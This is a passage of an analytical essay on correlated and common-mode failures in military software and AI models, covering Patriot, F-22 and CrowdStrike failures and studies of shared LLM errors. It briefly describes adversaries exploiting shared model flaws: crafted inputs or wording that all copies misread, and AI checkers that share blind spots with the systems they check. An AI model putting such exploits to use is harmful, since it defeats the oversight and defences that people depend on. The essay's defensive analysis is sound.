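If *p* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, each unit fails once in a hundred times, and a tenth of those failures are shared. The probability that both units fail is then 0.9² × 0.01² = 0.000081 from separate failures plus 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 from the shared cause, or about 0.0011 in total. If all failures were independent, it would be 0.01², or 0.0001. A shared cause behind a tenth of the failures therefore makes losing both units about 11 times as likely.

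The obvious response is to add more copies. With *n* units, the separate part becomes (1 − *b*)ⁿ*p*ⁿ, which shrinks very quickly, but the shared part is still *bp*:

| Number of units | All fail, if independent | All fail, if *b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |
| 10 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.00100 |

The second unit helps a lot, the third helps a little, and the other seven add almost nothing, because a shared cause that disables three units also disables ten. To get below 0.001, engineers have to make failures rarer or make the units less alike.

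Rausand reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, uses a checklist of about 40 questions to estimate *b*. The resulting values are 0.5 to 5 percent for the computers that process signals and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and valves. These values suit hardware, where much of the failure comes from parts that wear out one by one. Software doesn't wear out, and two copies of a program that receive the same input in the same state will normally make the same mistake, so *b* is close to 1 for failures that come from the program itself. With *b* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.01, two copies both fail with a probability of about 0.009, so the second copy is nearly worthless as a backup.

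The model is crude. Rausand notes that it assumes a shared cause affects either every unit or none, while real shared causes often affect only some. It also holds *p* constant, so if engineers remove a shared cause and lower *b*, the formula wrongly predicts more separate failures.

*An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) makes a more basic objection, that such calculations treat failures as random events when software doesn't fail at random. A program that mishandles a certain input will mishandle it every time. For software, *p* therefore measures how often the program receives an input it mishandles. A figure from peacetime may be far too low in war, especially if an enemy finds such an input and supplies it on purpose. The formula still shows why identical copies don't help, but it can't give a precise probability of failure in battle.

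### Shared flaws in practice

In February 2007 a group of F-22s, then the newest American fighters, left Hawaii on their first deployment across the Pacific. When they crossed the international date line, their computers failed. Scharre writes that there were eight aircraft and that all their onboard computer systems shut down. Other accounts describe six aircraft and a partial failure that included navigation, fuel systems and some communications. The pilots tried to restart the systems but couldn't. Tanker aircraft flying with them, which had different computers, led them back to Hawaii. Programmers fixed the error within about two days.

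The failure happened without any enemy action, because the testers had missed how the software would react to the date line, a well-known feature of the map. The tankers could help because they ran different software, whereas a spare F-22 would have crossed the same line with the same program and failed in the same way.

On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery assigned to protect the air base there had failed to engage the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's audit agency, attributes the failure to a rounding error in the battery's clock.

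The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second from when the crew switched it on. To predict where an incoming missile would appear next, it had to convert that count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer could keep only 24 binary digits. Each tenth of a second therefore came out too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths, the error had grown to 0.34 seconds. This shifted the area where the radar searched for the Scud by 687 meters, so the radar searched the wrong place and the battery never fired.

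Army engineers had designed the Patriot to shoot at aircraft in Europe and to stay in one place for only a few hours. The Army already had a warning from Israeli crews, who were also using the Patriot against Scuds and had recorded their systems' performance. Their data reached the Patriot office in Alabama on February 11 and showed that the search area had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. At that rate a battery would lose its target after about 20 hours, but officials didn't do that calculation. They assumed that other crews weren't running their batteries for so long. The office released corrected software on February 16 and on February 21 warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The correction arrived in Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack. Until then, restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have kept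 the error small.

Patriot batteries running the same software as the one at Dhahran shared its flaw, but each battery's error depended on how long ago its crew had last restarted it. A recently restarted battery could still track a Scud when a neighboring one couldn't. A shared flaw causes simultaneous failure only if the units also meet the trigger at about the same time, as the F-22s did when they crossed the International Date Line in formation.

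On July 19, 2024, millions of computers received the flaw and the trigger together. The security company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to Windows machines running Falcon, its software for detecting intruders, which operates deep inside the operating system. According to the company's later explanation, the file required 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. An automatic check had passed the file because it wrongly assumed that the program supplied all 21. When Falcon tried to read the 21st input, it read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed.

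Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many of them belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but technicians still had to repair many machines by hand because they crashed each time they started. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, some of them days later because crews and aircraft were in the wrong places. The crashes were a common-mode failure, and the later cancellations were a cascade. Computers running Apple's operating systems or Linux kept working because CrowdStrike hadn't sent them the file.

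The Patriot office took ten days to get its software correction from Alabama to Dhahran, and soldiers died the day before it arrived. CrowdStrike could send an update to its customers within minutes, which is why a faulty one crashed so many machines before anyone noticed. A military that connects all its copies of a model to one update service can repair them faster, but a bad update can also break every copy at once. It can reduce that risk by updating a few units first and waiting to see whether they fail before updating the rest.

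### Why AI sharpens the problem

All these failures came from ordinary software. AI models add to the danger because militaries can use them for jobs that people used to do, and people are less alike than copies of a program. Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers across a battlefield are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in exactly the same way, and that this variety protects an army from mass failure. The protection is only partial, because soldiers with the same training who receive the same false report may well err together. But their *b* is surely lower than that of a hundred drones running models with identical weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds).

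The damage from a shared flaw also depends on how much harm each copy can do before someone intervenes. Scharre compares weapons that could all use the same seeker and targeting program to find enemy radars. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes toward a radar a person has chosen, and if it hits the wrong thing, the crew can stop firing. A Harpy searches on its own for more than two and a half hours, but it can destroy only one target. An autonomous drone with several missiles, which was hypothetical when Scharre wrote, could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. Scharre therefore wants militaries to add up the damage all the copies in operation could do if they failed together, even if each one fails less often than a human would.

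A flaw in a neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, is also hard to find by inspection. The Patriot's engineers could locate the faulty calculation and correct it within days. A neural network has no single line of code to correct, because its behavior comes from millions or billions of weights adjusted together in training. Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition networks that were generally about as good as humans identified animals and other objects in images that looked like static or wavy lines, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. No one could have predicted that by reading the weights. Nine years later, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, still advise organizations to treat language models as largely opaque.

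Engineers can test for flaws, but war is likely to involve inputs that the tests didn't include. The Patriot was used against a target more than twice as fast as the aircraft it was designed to shoot down, and its crew left it running for days. A vision model may encounter smoke, burned-out vehicles, improvised armor and decoys that rarely appear in its training images. All copies of the model have the same gaps because they were trained on the same images.

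Adapting the copies to different jobs may not help much. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, point out that developers often retrain only a small part of an existing large model, so the adapted versions probably keep the original's weaknesses. They also warn of a monoculture, in which everyone relies on the same model because there is often only one "best" model for a given set of data. They recommend developing several different models for each task. The claim about a single best model fits language models less well now that several companies offer comparable ones. It may fit small drones better, since they can run only compact models.

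Reid and colleagues give an example of how this can deceive the people in charge. A bank uses five AI agents to detect fraud, with separate tasks such as monitoring transactions and scoring risks. All five are adapted from one base model. Criminals find wording that the base model misreads, and all five agents miss the fraud. Because the agents agree, the system reports high confidence, even though their judgments are not independent. A targeting cell with several AI assistants could make the same error, and requiring several of them to agree before a strike would give little protection. Even models from different companies fail together more often than chance would predict.

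### When one well-tested system is better

If ten teams each build a separate system with a tenth of the budget, they will probably test less thoroughly than one team with all of it, so a single shared system may fail less often than any of the ten. It may also improve faster, since a flaw that one user finds can be corrected for everyone. For example, Israeli recordings exposed a fault in American Patriot batteries because both armies used the same system.

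The Space Shuttle's flight software is the best evidence for this view. Scharre reports that ordinary software contains 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines and that rigorous testing has sometimes cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. He says NASA reached zero. Leveson calls that a myth but agrees that the software had extraordinarily few errors. She credits detailed requirements set before coding began, realistic tests, extensive records and NASA's direct control of the work. Even so, NASA carried a backup program written by a different contractor.

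The Shuttle had about 500,000 lines of code, and Scharre considers NASA's method unworkable for something like the F-35 fighter, which has more than 20 million. At 0.1 errors per thousand lines, the F-35 would have about 2,000 errors. Leveson doubts that the method can work for AI at all and would keep AI out of nuclear command. Her reasons are nearly as strong now as they were in 2019, because nobody can fully specify what a tank looks like or check a neural network line by line against such a specification.

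How reliable a single shared system must be to be the better choice for the ten batteries depends on what counts as a disaster. If even one failure is intolerable, the shared system is better even when it is no more reliable than the separate ones, because only one system can fail instead of ten. This is an argument for using the same heavily tested lock on all nuclear weapons. If losses simply add up, as when supply trucks break down, the shared system is better as long as it fails less often than the average separate one.

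It is much harder for a shared program to outperform independent ones when the force can tolerate a few failures but not many. With ten independent batteries, fewer than seven work in only 0.1 percent of raids. A shared program would have to fail in less than 0.1 percent of raids to do better, or about one-fiftieth as often as each of the programs it replaces. To be reasonably sure of that, testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure, under conditions that resemble the war, because a program that fails once in a thousand trials still has a 5 percent chance of passing 3,000 in a row.

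That comparison assumes that the ten programs fail independently. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, the chance of losing four or more batteries is almost 0.6 percent under the beta-factor model. To match that, the single program has to be only about nine times as reliable as each of the ten, which a well-funded team might achieve.

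## Whether independently built systems fail independently

The ten air-defense batteries gain a great deal from having ten different programs, but only if the programs fail in different raids. Buying them from ten contractors doesn't guarantee this. Contractors who never talk to one another may still misread the same sentence in the specification, or write software that performs poorly against the same kind of missile. Two systems co-fail when they fail on the same input, whatever the cause.

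In 1978, two computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. The method works only if the versions rarely fail together. A 1986 experiment tested that assumption.

### One missile program, written 27 times

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The program receives a set of two-dimensional points and checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, such as whether three of the points fit inside a circle of a given size. It then combines the answers according to its settings and launches only if every combined result is true.

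The students worked in Pascal and did not communicate. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to be included. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output values differed from those of a reference program. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Knight, Leveson and Susan Brilliant later traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

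The students had not copied each other, but they had similar training, and the geometry included tricky cases that many of them got wrong. After this result, and given the cost of paying several teams to do one job, N-version programming remained in use only in a few fields that need very high reliability.

### The same program, written by AI agents

AI has removed most of the cost of building several versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write, run and correct code by themselves. It kept the original specification, the 200-case entry test and the million random inputs, but replaced the students with 23 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen, running in five agent systems. Each model had to write one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts,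 12 produced no usable program, five crashed at once and four gave wrong answers in the entry test. The other 48 passed.

Twenty-seven of the programs, more than half, made no mistake in a million inputs, while the worst failed 10,469 times. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 115 inputs, but they did so on 429.

That comparison makes the programs look more independent than they were, because most of the expected 115 coincidences come from the one very bad program, which failed so often that it would coincide with others by chance. The 17 Rust programs allow a clearer comparison. Independence predicts about five coincidences among them, but Ron and colleagues counted 419. They also counted 419 among the Python programs and among the Pascal programs. Since the total for all 48 programs was only 429, almost exactly the same inputs must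 have been involved each time.

One geometric mistake explains most of this. Two of the 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) form a very flat triangle. A circle of radius 5 around the middle of the long side contains them all, but the circle through the three points has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake will report that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6, although they do.

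The mistake appeared across different agent systems and programming languages, differences that a buyer would rely on to make failures independent. Among pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs. The figure for pairs in different programming languages was 81 of 146. Only the programs from OpenAI's Codex agent had no failures.

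A smaller group of failures came from the specification, which leaves open whether a program should measure an angle from the inside or the outside. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they sometimes give different results under the specification's rounding rule. Some Gemini programs measured the angle one way and the reference program the other, so it's debatable whether those Gemini programs were wrong.

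Combining programs still helped. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three, 17,296 in all, and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68 percent of the groups never failed, compared with 56 percent of the single programs. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program.

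The 419 failures again come from the shared mistake. Of all the groups, 5,452 failed at least once. If each of these had failed on those 419 inputs and no others, the average number of failures across all groups would be 132, almost exactly the reported figure. Voting removed nearly every error that only one program made but left the shared one almost untouched. The figures are consistent with about 18 of the 48 programs containing the shared mistake. In that case, a program picked at random would have it 38 percent of the time, and a majority of a random group of three would have it 31 percent of the time.

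On the same assumption, when one randomly chosen program fails, a second fails on the same input about one time in seven. If the programs failed independently, the second would fail about one time in 2,600.

### Why separate teams fail together

A year before Knight and Leveson's experiment, David Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained how programs can fail together even when their programmers have no contact. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) restates their argument for AI systems. The argument's only assumption is that some situations are harder than others for everyone.

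1. Call the difficulty of a situation *d*. It is the chance that a newly written program fails in that situation.
2. The overall failure rate of a program is the average of *d* over all the situations it will meet.
3. Two teams work separately, so within any one situation their failures are independent. The chance that both programs fail there is *d* × *d*, or *d*².
4. The overall chance that both fail is therefore the average of *d*².
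5. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Rearranging this gives

P(both fail) = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be the squared mean. The variance added to it is never negative, so two programs written this way fail together at least that often, and exactly that often only if every situation is equally hard. The first program's failure is evidence that the situation is hard, which makes the second program more likely to fail in it too.

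Suppose 99 percent of situations are easy, with a failure chance of 0.001, and 1 percent are hard, with a failure chance of 0.5.

| | Easy situations (99%) | Hard situations (1%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version fails | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Two versions both fail | 0.000001 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
| Both fail, if independent | | | 0.000036 |

When one of the two versions fails, the other also fails 42 percent of the time, about 70 times the 0.6 percent expected if they failed independently.

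Extra versions help more here than extra copies did in the beta-factor model, where the benefit stopped after two or three. The chance that ten versions all fail is only about one in 100,000, because each has an even chance of handling a hard situation. But this helps only if someone knows which version is right. A majority vote would reject one correct answer if the other nine were wrong, and in hard situations, where each version fails half the time, the majority also fails half the time. Voting among three would lower the overall failure rate only from 0.006 to 0.005. If the hard situations had a difficulty above one half, voting would make the results in them worse. Voting did so little in the AI experiment because the 419 inputs had a difficulty of about 0.38, just below one half.

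A single shared program therefore doesn't have to be as reliable to compete with ten separate ones. The share of failures with a common cause, *b* in the beta-factor model, is about 0.15 for the AI-written launch programs and about 0.4 in the invented example. The table lists these values alongside the ones already worked out for the city with ten batteries.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Four or more of ten separate programs fail | How many times as reliable one shared program must be |
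|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | about 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | about 9 |
| 0.15 | 0.8% | about 6 |
| 0.42 | 2.1% | a little over 2 |

The new figures favor the shared program somewhat too much, because in the model a common cause disables all ten batteries, whereas most of the 48 launch programs did not contain the common mistake.

### When a different method beats independence

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the argument in 1989 by letting the two programs come from different methods, each with its own hard situations. If *d*₁ is the difficulty of a situation for one method and *d*₂ its difficulty for the other, the chance that both fail is the average of *d*₁ × *d*₂, which gives

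P(both fail) = (mean of *d*₁) × (mean of *d*₂) + covariance of *d*₁ and *d*₂

The covariance is positive when situations that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, so two methods with opposite weaknesses can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

If the second method in the example has the same overall failure rate but a different 1 percent of situations are hard for it, the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.001 in each method's hard 1 percent and 0.001 × 0.001 in the remaining 98 percent. The overall chance that both fail is then 0.000011, which is less than a third of the rate if failures were independent and about 1/230 of the rate for two versions built by the same method.

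This benefit is easily lost, though. If just a tenth of the hard situations are hard for both methods, the methods fail together about seven times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Pairing a radar with a camera helps in fog, which blinds only the camera. But an inflatable tank with a metallic coating may fool both, and enemies have good reason to build such decoys.

Littlewood and Miller showed that opposite weaknesses are mathematically possible, but their result doesn't tell a buyer which real products have them. Organizational separation is a poor guide. The widely used engineering standard IEEE 1012 treats software checking as independent when the checkers are technically, managerially and financially separate from the developers. Ghanem points out that two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model. Even companies with different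 models usually train them on much the same public text and code.

Ghanem proposes measuring independence directly by planting flaws in a system without its builder's help, then comparing how often a checker misses those flaws with how often it misses the builder's own. Equal rates would mean that builder and checker are independent, while a higher miss rate for the builder's flaws would mean that they share blind spots. Tools that don't learn from examples, such as mathematical proof checkers, should have different blind spots from a neural network for the kinds of fault they cover. AI models from one family may fail together when they build, defend and test the same system, but Ghanem acknowledges that this is a hypothesis. The evidence so far comes mostly from models doing the same job side by side.

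### How much models gain from one another

The launch program is a single task, and it is famous enough that the models' training data may have included discussions of it. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with five programming languages and 224 programming-contest problems. A majority vote of three programs raised reliability from 88 to 90 percent, and a vote of five raised it to 91. This was about 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. When all the programs in a vote came from one model, the figure was only about a quarter.

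Changing the instructions made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. Nogueira and colleagues tried a plain request, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. A supplier who gives five copies of a model different roles therefore adds very little diversity.

Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. The share of program pairs that failed together significantly more often than chance rose from 66 percent on ordinary tests to 72 percent on edge cases. The average overlap score rose more sharply, from 2.0 to 3.4, but much of that rise came from having about twice as many edge-case tests, since the score grows with the number of tests even when the underlying correlation stays the same. The greater overlap is still a concern for militaries, because their systems receive more unusual inputs in war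 than in peacetime.

### The same wrong answer

When two systems make the same error, they seem to confirm each other, and the people using them lose the warning that a disagreement could have given. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions that both had answered wrongly.

Their first collection had 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. Models choosing at random among the wrong options would match a third of the time, but the pairs matched 60 percent of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42 percent of the time against 13 percent by chance. (These figures apply only after both models have failed. They don't show how often that happens.)

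When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the software company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A military that bought models from two companies might not find out that they were nearly the same.

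Even unrelated models can be expected to share some errors, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If a question has one plausible wrong option and two absurd ones, models that get it wrong will pick the plausible one. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question favors a particular wrong answer, then counted only agreement beyond that level, and some remained. For military purposes, this correction may remove too much, because enemies design decoys to be plausible wrong answers.

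The evidence that better models are more alike is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that better models' wrong answers match more often, while Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their group had more distinctive failures. Both results can be true. Strong models avoid the easy errors that weak models share, so they may fail fewer of the same tests. The questions they still get wrong may be the ones with a very tempting wrong answer, so when two strong models both fail, they tend to give the same wrong answer.

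Agreement is also weak evidence when it comes from one model answering repeatedly. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed tests in which 53 students put each question to a model 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, when at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate. In a smaller check across companies, Ding found that GPT models shared wrong answers with two of three Claude models more often than chance would explain.

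### Forecasts

Forecasting is the task in these studies closest to predicting what an enemy will do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect a single forecaster with some noise.

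An error correlation of 0.77 can't establish that the models share a way of thinking. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Both models in a pair face the same outcome, and this alone pushes their errors together. Two forecasters who know nothing and never talk might give unrelated answers that average 40 percent and typically vary by 20 points. If 40 percent of the events happen, their errors will still have a correlation of about 0.86.

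The study's other results are better evidence. All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so a staff that averaged their forecasts would keep the bias. The human forecasters on Metaculus were considerably more accurate than any of the models. Spiro found no clear sign that these forecasters had picked up the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, though the sample was too small to rule this out. Even before ChatGPT, the human errors seemed to vary by subject in the same way as the models' errors, possibly because the models had learned human biases from their training text. If that pattern holds beyond the five subject categories compared, a human reviewer is a less independent check on a model than a military might hope.

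### When every model is wrong

All these measurements concern pairs, but a military with five different systems also needs to know how often all five will fail at once, and that can't be calculated from pairwise figures. Suppose three systems each fail in 20 of 1,000 situations, and each pair has five failures in common. All three systems fail together five times if every pair shares the same five failures, but never if each pair shares a different five.

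Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly counted joint failures among 67 language models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2 percent), every model was wrong. A standard statistical model that Chen fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3 percent. On five of 63 hard programming problems, 18 models all failed.

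The mathematics figure may be too high. The best single model scored only 84 percent, and much older models have scored above 95 percent on the same benchmark, so the automatic grader may have rejected some correct answers. The figure is also based on only 17 joint failures, which gives it a wide statistical uncertainty range of about 3 to 8 percent.

Chen's other test is more informative because it changes only the form of the question. On one set of graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen asked 79 of the questions again without the answer options, there were ten (12.7 percent) that every model got wrong. Multiple choice hides joint failure because, among dozens of models, at least one is likely to pick the right option by luck or elimination. A headquarters assessing an enemy's intentions has no list of options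 guaranteed to include the right one, so joint failure in open-ended military work may be more common than multiple-choice results suggest.

If every system gives a wrong answer, neither a voting program nor a commander can get a right one by choosing among the answers. In the Relational Staff that Jensen and Strohmeyer described, several teams of AI agents each write a plan and a human picks one. If all the teams miss the same minefield, the commander can avoid it only by rejecting every plan.

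Different models still fail much more independently than repeated attempts by one model. In Chen's experiments, errors had a correlation of 0.80 among several samples from the same model and 0.42 among six different models of similar quality.

### Gaps in the data

Some shared failures come from the training data, and building more models doesn't prevent them. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two reasons a model may get a particular case wrong. Training involves random choices, so one run can produce a model that fails where another would have succeeded. Training several models on the same data helps with these errors. But if the data contain no example of the case, every run is likely to fail on it, and Cohen and colleagues prove that in general only more data can help.

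Suppose a rare type of launcher appears in one of every 1,000 images. An archive of 1,000 images has a 37 percent chance of containing none, in which case every model trained on it may miss the launcher, no matter how many models there are. With 5,000 images, the chance of containing none falls below 1 percent, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 2,300 more images. The proof covers an idealized kind of classification and assumes that new images come from the same source as the situations the model will face. That assumption fails if the enemy later builds a new launcher, because existing images can't include it.

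Shared training data can therefore undo the diversity gained by using different models. A military might buy vision models from five companies through an open competition, but if it gives all five the same archive to train on, the models will have the same gaps.

A buyer usually can't inspect a company's training data or model weights. Tieman and Markou looked for a sign of shared weaknesses in models' output alone. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compared them using a file-compression program. When two texts share patterns, compressing them together saves more space than compressing each separately. After removing the effect of which characters the texts contain, they ranked pairs of models by how different the remaining patterns were. Pairs with more different patterns shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. The excess agreement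 on wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different, where 0 means no more than chance and 1 is the maximum.

Similarity in the meaning of two models' answers predicted almost nothing about whether they failed together, so models that express different opinions may still share the same weaknesses. The compression measure is also a weak predictor. After adjustment for the models' ability and the meaning of their answers, its correlation with shared failure was −0.216, which accounts for about 5 percent of the remaining variation. The measure could help a military decide which models to test together, but the military would still need to run the tests.

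### What monoculture theory assumes

Economists and philosophers have debated a related question, whether it is bad for many decision-makers to use the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two firms that hire one person each, one after the other. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice. If each makes its own ranking, the second firm judges independently and may notice someone the first underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough for each firm to want it, yet even without a malfunction, the two firms together hire worse people than if neither had used it.

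Two commands that pick targets from one ranked list are in a similar position. But the proof assumes that the firms' own rankings err independently. If the recruiters went to the same schools and look for the same things, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, a second judgment adds less. The result also holds only for algorithms that are moderately better than the firms' own rankings, because a sufficiently accurate algorithm is best for everybody.

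Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject most objections to monoculture but accept that a single algorithm wastes information when it is no better than each of the algorithms it replaces. They propose combining those algorithms into one system, which can do at least as well as using them separately, though they doubt that this is always practical. Applied to the military, their argument implies that the benefit comes from models with different errors, which can run on a shared platform. Separate platforms running similar models would bring little of this benefit.

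### From test questions to targets

The models in these studies are mostly a year or more behind the best current ones.

| Study | Newest models tested | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Mostly from 2024 or earlier, such as Llama 3.2 | Multiple-choice questions, rating job applications |
| Spiro | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | Forecasts |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 (2025), with a small check on newer Claude models | Science and mathematics questions |
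| Nogueira and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) | Contest programming |
| Ron and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | One missile-launch program |
| Chen | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | Mathematics, science, programming |
| Tieman and Markou | GPT-5.6 (2026) | Ten question-answering tests |

The age of this evidence matters less than it might seem. Installing a model on a classified network takes so long that military users often work with older ones, and the pattern of shared failure has persisted from the students of 1986 to the models of 2026. But the size of the effect can't be carried over, because it varies a great deal between tasks and newer models could increase or reduce it.

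A larger problem is that every study in the table tested language models on text, not the vision models that label vehicles in drone footage. The studies also gave every model the same question. Two fielded systems may watch a target through different sensors, which could make them more independent than the tests suggest. They may also rely on the same false report, which would make them less independent.

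Planning is even harder to study. Researchers can count failures on programs and quizzes because those have answer keys. As Pfaff noted, there may be no right answer to check a plan against, even afterwards. If three models recommend the same flanking attack, they may share an error or the attack may be the best move, and counting agreements can't distinguish between the two.

Finally, Ron and colleagues drew their million inputs at random, whereas an enemy chooses which situations to create. Under Eckhardt and Lee's formula, that can make joint failures much more common. In the example, hard situations made up 1 percent of the total, and two versions failed together once in 400 situations. If an enemy learns what the hard situations look like and creates them until they make up 20 percent, the same two versions fail together once in 20.

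## What an enemy gains from one weakness

An enemy who learns which inputs a model misreads can keep the flaw secret until the first day of a war, then create those inputs often. If a vision model misreads one image in a million, peacetime trials may never include one of those images, but an enemy who knows of one could paint it on the roof of every truck.

In the Second World War, the German army, air force and navy all enciphered radio messages with versions of the Enigma machine. British codebreakers read much of this traffic for years, and Britain hid their success, for example by sending a patrol plane to "discover" a convoy it already knew about. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines a version with a fourth rotor, which protected their traffic for about ten months while the codebreakers went on reading air force messages. The codebreakers regained access with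 the help of captured codebooks, and because the new machine could still be set to work like the old one.

An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a flaw. It usually loses its value soon after someone uses it, because the victim may notice and repair the flaw. The larger the share of a force that one exploit can affect, the more reason an enemy has to save it for a decisive moment.

### The argument against software monoculture

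In September 2003, a few weeks after the Blaster worm had infected hundreds of thousands of Windows computers, seven security specialists published a warning about the world's dependence on Microsoft. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that it had created a software monoculture, a population of machines that run the same software and so share its flaws. Their argument has five steps:

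1. All large programs contain flaws, and attackers will find some of them before the maker does.
2. Machines that run the same program have the same flaws, so an attack that works on one works on all.
3. The machines are connected, and each one that an attacker captures can attack others. An attack can therefore spread faster than people can repair the machines.
4. The damage from a single flaw grows with the number of machines that share it.
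5. Nobody can remove every flaw, so the way to limit the damage is to limit how many machines share one program.

*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* suggested that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry. Its publisher was a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors, which may explain why so much of the report is about monopoly.

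The third step applies to a platform such as Maven, whose users are all connected, but not to drones that have lost their radio links, since they can't infect one another. The argument holds for those drones even without this step, because an enemy can show the same painted roof to each one in turn.

The last step is the weakest, because faster repair can also limit the damage, and splitting a force among several programs helps only if the others don't have the same flaw. There may also be too few programs to choose from. Bradner (2004) calculated that if an organization used operating systems from ten vendors who shared no code, any one flaw would put only about 10 percent of its machines at risk. But he doubted that anyone could find more than three suitable systems, and called the talk of monoculture "accurate but irrelevant".

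### What uniform systems do better

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, replied that the usual warning is oversimplified. In 2007 they had run a workshop for the US Air Force, which was about to install nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop's findings, reported in Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, distinguish three kinds of attack.

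| Attack | What it exploits | One uniform system | Several different systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | A mistake in how someone set up a machine | Experts can design one setup and lock it down everywhere | More setups, so more mistakes |
| Technology | An error in the program itself | One exploit works everywhere | One exploit works on some machines |
| Trust | One machine's trust in another | The enemy has one kind of machine to break into | The enemy can break into the weakest kind and spread from there |

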